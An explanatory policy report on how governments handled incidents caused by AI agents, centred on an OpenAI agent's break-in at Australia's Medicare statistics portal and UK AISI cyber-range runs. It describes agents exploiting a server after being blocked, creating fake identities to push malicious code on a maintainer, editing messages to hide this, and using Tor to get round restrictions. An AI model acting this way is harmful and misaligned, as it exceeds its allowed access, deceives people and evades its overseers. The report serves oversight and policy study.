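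OpenAI's experience supports both sides of this argument. It left most of its losses of control out of its public reports, which suggests that companies hold back what might hurt them. But it apparently gave California the full count after a subpoena, without any known promise of immunity. As a sensible compromise, a state could agree not to use a company's own report as evidence while keeping its power to demand the logs and sue over negligence.

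Confidentiality alone protects an AI company less than it protects a pilot. A report about an unnamed airliner could come from any of thousands of flights, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If an anonymized report described a large developer whose agents attacked a model-hosting company, readers would know which developer it was. It therefore matters more who receives the report. Pilots report to NASA, which doesn't prosecute them, but the Federal Trade Commission's chair sits on the task force designing the AI reporting system.

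In cybersecurity, Congress has offered companies legal protection to encourage them to share information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. The act was due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

At that meeting, on 12 November, the task force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months. Accounts differ on who would benefit. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, says the aim is to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* says the relief is for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. On Geller's account, Hugging Face would get the protection but OpenAI might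 not, so the proposal would do little to make developers more candid.

### Too many reports or too few

A broad reporting duty could make serious incidents hard to find among trivial ones. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack involved roughly 10,000 agents. If 1 percent of them had nearly crossed a boundary, that test would have produced about 100 near-miss reports, and CAISI's budget is too small for it to investigate them all.

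Near misses are valuable because they reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its definition of an incident, although it notes that experts had not agreed on a definition. Regulators could let developers report near misses in monthly batches with a few standard details, and require urgent individual reports only when an agent leaves the developer's systems or deceives its monitors. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favours a mixed approach, based on a study of reporting systems in other sectors.

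Incidents can also come from models that these laws don't cover. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads itself between computers. SB 53 encourages reports about smaller models but doesn't require them. Matias and Zhang want independent reporting that doesn't depend on a large developer noticing the problem.

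There is little sign so far that developers are filing many incident reports, and no report filed under SB 53 or the EU rules appears to be public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Even a summary with no incidents would help lawmakers judge whether the threshold is too high.

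## How have other governments responded?

OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into a government server, and Australia had no law requiring it to report the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that the decision to notify was up to them, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The Australian government now wants to make such reports compulsory. Britain has skilled testers but no frontier AI law. The European Union has a law, but has been able to enforce it against these developers only since August 2026. China and the United States have agreed on a channel for discussing incidents.

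### The break-in at Medicare's statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and researchers use one of its websites to look up aggregate statistics. In June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare site. It broke in at around 4 or 5 am Canberra time on 19 June. Some accounts give the date as 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

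The site blocked some of the agent's requests. The agent then found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. The test file did no known damage, but it showed that the agent could write to a government server as well as read from it.

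OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials. Ministers agreed that the direct harm was minor. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal was an old system and that the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to the government's newer, better-protected platform.

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, also said the agents' activity on three other health and crime-statistics websites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. The agents may have obtained only public information there, but according to the later timeline, the agent tried to reach non-public data at one of the three, the Institute of Health and Welfare. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public.

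### Where the 97 days went

The public learned of the break-in 97 days after it happened. Emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, make it possible to divide up the delay:

| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August |
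| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, once staff had opened its email, Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | OpenAI, the prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of those days. It found the break-in only through a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it had started after the attack on Hugging Face. It then waited four weeks before emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check.

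The email was about a "security vulnerability". It explained that an OpenAI model had used the flaw, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but it must have looked a lot like the other tips in that inbox. Staff spent the next few days confirming that the flaw was real. The Australian prime minister's office, National Cyber Security Coordinator and AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

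Australia already had a plan for major AI incidents. *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, puts them under the government's general crisis framework. But that framework is of little use until someone recognizes a crisis, and the people who first read the email were checking a software flaw.

### The prime minister's announcement

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the break-in in New York on 23 September, local time. He had already phoned Sam Altman to express "Australia's extreme concern", according to *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report calls the break-in the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" and that OpenAI had taken far too long to tell the government.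 He set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

The tabled messages show that in the days before the announcement, government staff worried that OpenAI might disclose the breach before Canberra was ready to. They may have wanted time to check other systems, or they may have wanted the prime minister to announce it first. He announced the breach five days after his office learned of it, which is quick for incidents of this kind.

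### OpenAI before the Australian parliament

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to testify before a parliamentary committee on AI. Altman had declined an invitation to a US Senate hearing the week before. The committee has 12 members, drawn from the governing Labor party, the opposition Liberals and independents. Its chair, Labor's Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

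Kwon apologized and gave two reasons for the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the company wanted to know more of the facts before it contacted anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said staff saw the break-in as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. This explains why OpenAI wrote to a security inbox instead of a minister. The first reason is weaker, because a company can notify a victim and say that it doesn't have all the facts yet. Kwon accepted this and said OpenAI would now notify victims even when it has only partial information.

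There is some evidence that OpenAI now reports incidents sooner. The week before the hearing, it told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon credited real-time monitoring, which sets off an alarm when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. OpenAI therefore improved by detecting the hack sooner as well as by being more willing to disclose it.

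The most uncomfortable exchange for the government was about detection. Kwon described the break-in as "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Services Australia apparently did not know that anyone had been on its server.

OpenAI was still searching for other incidents. According to Information Age, it had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about cases in which its agents did things nobody intended. The week before the hearing, the company said it was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records, using some 7,000 dedicated processors. The number of organizations is hard to compare with the 80-odd losses of control in California's lawsuit, since one escaped agent can reach several organizations and the same organization can be reached more than once.

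Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar case involving Australian government sites. This is reassuring if the search was good, but the committee had no obvious way to test the search, and Anthropic had only recently discovered its agents' visa applications to the US State Department.

### What Australia plans to do about it

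On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies and announced a new AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that breach security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly". Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

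The recommendations are weaker than the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an anonymous tracker's account that quotes the official text, the third recommendation is to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. The fourth suggests protecting companies that report incidents and near misses, with protections modelled on Australia's existing limits on how agencies may use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. So far, firm duties appear only in ministers' statements about what they will put in the bill.

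The eighth and most unusual recommendation is that officials consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. It would apply to a company that "fails to take reasonable steps" to stop harmful behaviour by a model it developed. The offence would avoid the difficulty of proving that anyone intended a break-in, because it would depend on what precautions the company took. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded."

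A court would still have to decide what counts as reasonable. In the Medicare case, a prosecutor could point to the agent's reduced safeguards and open internet access, and to the nearly two months in which OpenAI noticed nothing. The company could reply that few people had seen an agent behave this way before June, though that defence gets weaker with every incident. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run these companies to be criminally liable because he thinks they are too rich for fines to matter.

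OpenAI will face no criminal penalty over Medicare. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. The victim was a government agency, so the government could have made that report. Reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law, and whether the June incident would have breached the laws he was proposing. He did not directly answer either question.

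The government published the recommendations but not the review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Marles nevertheless told reporters that the review found "really good cybersecurity protections in place". The public can't check that claim without the review, though it may be true of the government's important systems. People do know that an agent got into one server by a fairly simple method and nobody noticed. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, complained that the plan doesn't say who will have the skills to test these models and investigate incidents.

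### When Britain's own tests went wrong

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. Most of its published work on hacking uses cyber ranges, which are networks built to resemble real ones. Researchers give an agent a task, such as finding a protected piece of data, and record how far it gets.

Between 25 and 28 July, UK AISI's researchers ran one such exercise 122 times with seven frontier models to compare a new range with an old one. They gave the agents live internet access to let them look for tools as a real attacker would, and switched off the models' cyber classifiers to measure underlying ability. In 10 runs, agents targeted real people and organizations. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's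 GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer. When somebody called this out in public, it edited its earlier messages and considered starting again under a new name. Agents also sent files to real people, hoping the recipients or their AI coding tools would run them. One agent left login details on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and agents in later runs found and used them.

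UK AISI discovered the incident on 28 July, when an agent set off an alert by using the anonymizing network Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But the runs had started three days earlier, so some of this activity may have gone unnoticed for much longer than an hour.

UK AISI published its account a week after the alert, including the number of runs, the conditions and a technical report on each case. OpenAI, by contrast, took 29 days to tell even the victim of the Medicare break-in. UK AISI had some advantages, because it was watching one exercise rather than searching billions of old runs, was less exposed to lawsuits and had no product to sell. But it also admitted that a British government test had caused attacks on members of the public, which it could have tried to keep quiet.

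Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, used the findings to defend the institute. He told The Indian Express that "AISI caught it and stopped it quickly" and that the government had created the institute to identify exactly this kind of behaviour. He also said that the agents' actions had failed. His account was a little too generous, because UK AISI reported that the most serious attempts failed but some actions had a limited effect on the real world, and the software's human maintainer, not the institute, rejected the malicious code. His view that the discovery was valuable is better supported, because UK AISI had never before seen an agent target real people in this way.

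By October, Narayan sounded more worried. Collins (2026) reports that he wanted more done about unauthorized activity by AI agents (*UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*).

### What an institute can do without legal powers

UK AISI's August report on the July runs named both companies and gave a count for each. This is decent evidence that UK AISI is willing to embarrass companies even though it depends on access they give voluntarily. Neither company objected. Anthropic said it was "grateful to the UK AISI for their leadership", and OpenAI called for better standards for test environments, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. OpenAI also disclosed a separate incident in its reply, in which a misconfigured test at the security company Irregular had let GPT-5.6 Sol exploit a real website.

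Publishing findings can get companies to fix problems and sometimes to admit more. It works best when the finding is specific and the developer cares about its reputation. Anthropic has also fixed weaknesses that government testers reported privately. A regulator with stronger powers but no technical staff would probably have achieved less in these cases, because it would not have known what to ask for.

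UK AISI could not have compelled OpenAI to hand over its logs after the Hugging Face incident, and it cannot require a company to let it test a model. Its access can also depend on the US government. As worded, the June 2026 order treated British government testers like any other foreigners and barred them from Anthropic's models. By 25 July, less than four weeks after the order ended, UK AISI was running Mythos 5, though it is unclear whether it had done so before.

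The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but the government's update on AI policy that month listed no bill on frontier models. A comprehensive bill would take years to write and would have to cover everything from hiring software to facial recognition. A short bill giving UK AISI the right to test frontier models and see incident logs would address these incidents sooner, although developers might then be less open with the institute than they are now.

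### The European Union's new powers

The EU already has the sort of law the committee in London wants. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission can require documents and information from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

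The AI Office has begun with the mildest of these powers, issuing its first binding requests for information. The requests resemble the letters that members of the US Congress sent to OpenAI. OpenAI could respond to Representative Greg Casar by referring him to its blog, but the Commission can fine a developer for incomplete or misleading answers, even if its model is safe.

The European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn under the EU AI Act could have the same effect as Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. But the Act sets out the grounds in public and gives the developer procedural rights, and the EU's Court of Justice can review a fine. Because these protections take time, the Commission would find it very hard to have a model withdrawn within a day of a phone call. The delay would be harmful if the danger were real, but useful if it turned out not to be.

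European officials have also tried to get access to the Mythos models, but the AI Act may not help them much. It applies to models that a developer places on the EU market, so if Anthropic offers Mythos only to chosen partners outside Europe, the AI Office probably can't order the company to give it access. Misuse of the model could still harm Europe's banks and power companies. As of July, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over access for its international partners, so European officials had to persuade both the company and Washington.

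### Allies after the June order

The order made no exception for allies. Companies and agencies in Canada, Britain and Australia lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, and the first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American.

On 22 June, ten days into the shutdown, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. They warned that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026). The agencies told organizations to strengthen basic security at once. American security officials joined this warning while another part of their government was preventing allies from using two of the best tools for finding flaws.

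In May, before the shutdown, Australian officials advised government bodies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected," according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The advice was sensible for agencies that had not installed the previous year's security patches. Agencies that followed it would also have been less affected by the shutdown.

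Australia's position had shifted by the end of the year. In October, security researchers used a powerful OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and several Australian government sites went offline for urgent repairs. In November, Burke said the government needed to use AI "to find vulnerabilities before others do", which is hard to do reliably if a foreign government can switch off the tool.

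Australia is responding by encouraging AI companies to train their models there, which it believes would give it more "access and influence". This may give it some influence, but access is less certain because the US Commerce Department's June letter required a licence to send the models abroad. A US government that wanted to cut off Australia could stop the next model from leaving the US.

### China and the incident channel

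Axios and Reuters reported that the United States announced an AI incident channel with China on 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The two governments also agreed to continue a broader dialogue about AI.

A channel like this would be most useful when one side can't tell an accident from an attack. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese hospital's network. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and might assume that an intelligence agency was behind it. The reverse could happen too. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* says the Australian Signals Directorate's annual threat report lists hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea, along with a new threat, the unintended actions of AI agents. A victim may struggle to tell which of these caused an intrusion.

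But American officials can pass on only what they know. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, and almost two months in the Medicare case. If Chinese officials had called on the first day, American officials could honestly have said only that they would ask the companies. The channel will work better if developers have to report incidents to their own government quickly, which US law does not yet require.

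### Speed, openness and power

China has not had to handle an incident of this kind in public, so there is little to compare. The other governments differ a good deal:

| | Speed | Openness | Power to compel a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About a day from Amazon's warning to the June order; no known federal order after Hugging Face | Published neither the evidence for the order nor its review framework | Strong but disputed, through export controls |
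| Australia | Nine days for OpenAI's email to reach the prime minister's office, then five to the public | Tabled almost 100 pages of messages; withheld the review | No dedicated AI regulator yet; bill due in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | About an hour from discovery to containment; a week to publication | Published the runs, the conditions and each case | None for UK AISI |
| European Union | Enforcement only since August 2026 | No incident report appears to be public | Strong and defined in law, but barely used |

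The US government did not always act, but it was the fastest when it did. It also explained its decisions the least. Britain was the most open, partly because its institute had no powers or penalties to justify. Australia's record is better than its nine-day delay suggests, because it is the only one of the four governments to have published its officials' own messages about an incident, including embarrassing ones. Only those messages show what caused the delay.

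Power to compel would have made less difference to the Medicare case than the table might suggest. Under a strict 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have reported the incident nearly four weeks sooner. The deadline would not have helped with the 54 days before that, when the company hadn't looked, or with an agency that did not know its server had been hacked. Australia's proposed duty to maintain security controls during a model's development targets that earlier period, but it will be much harder to enforce than a deadline.
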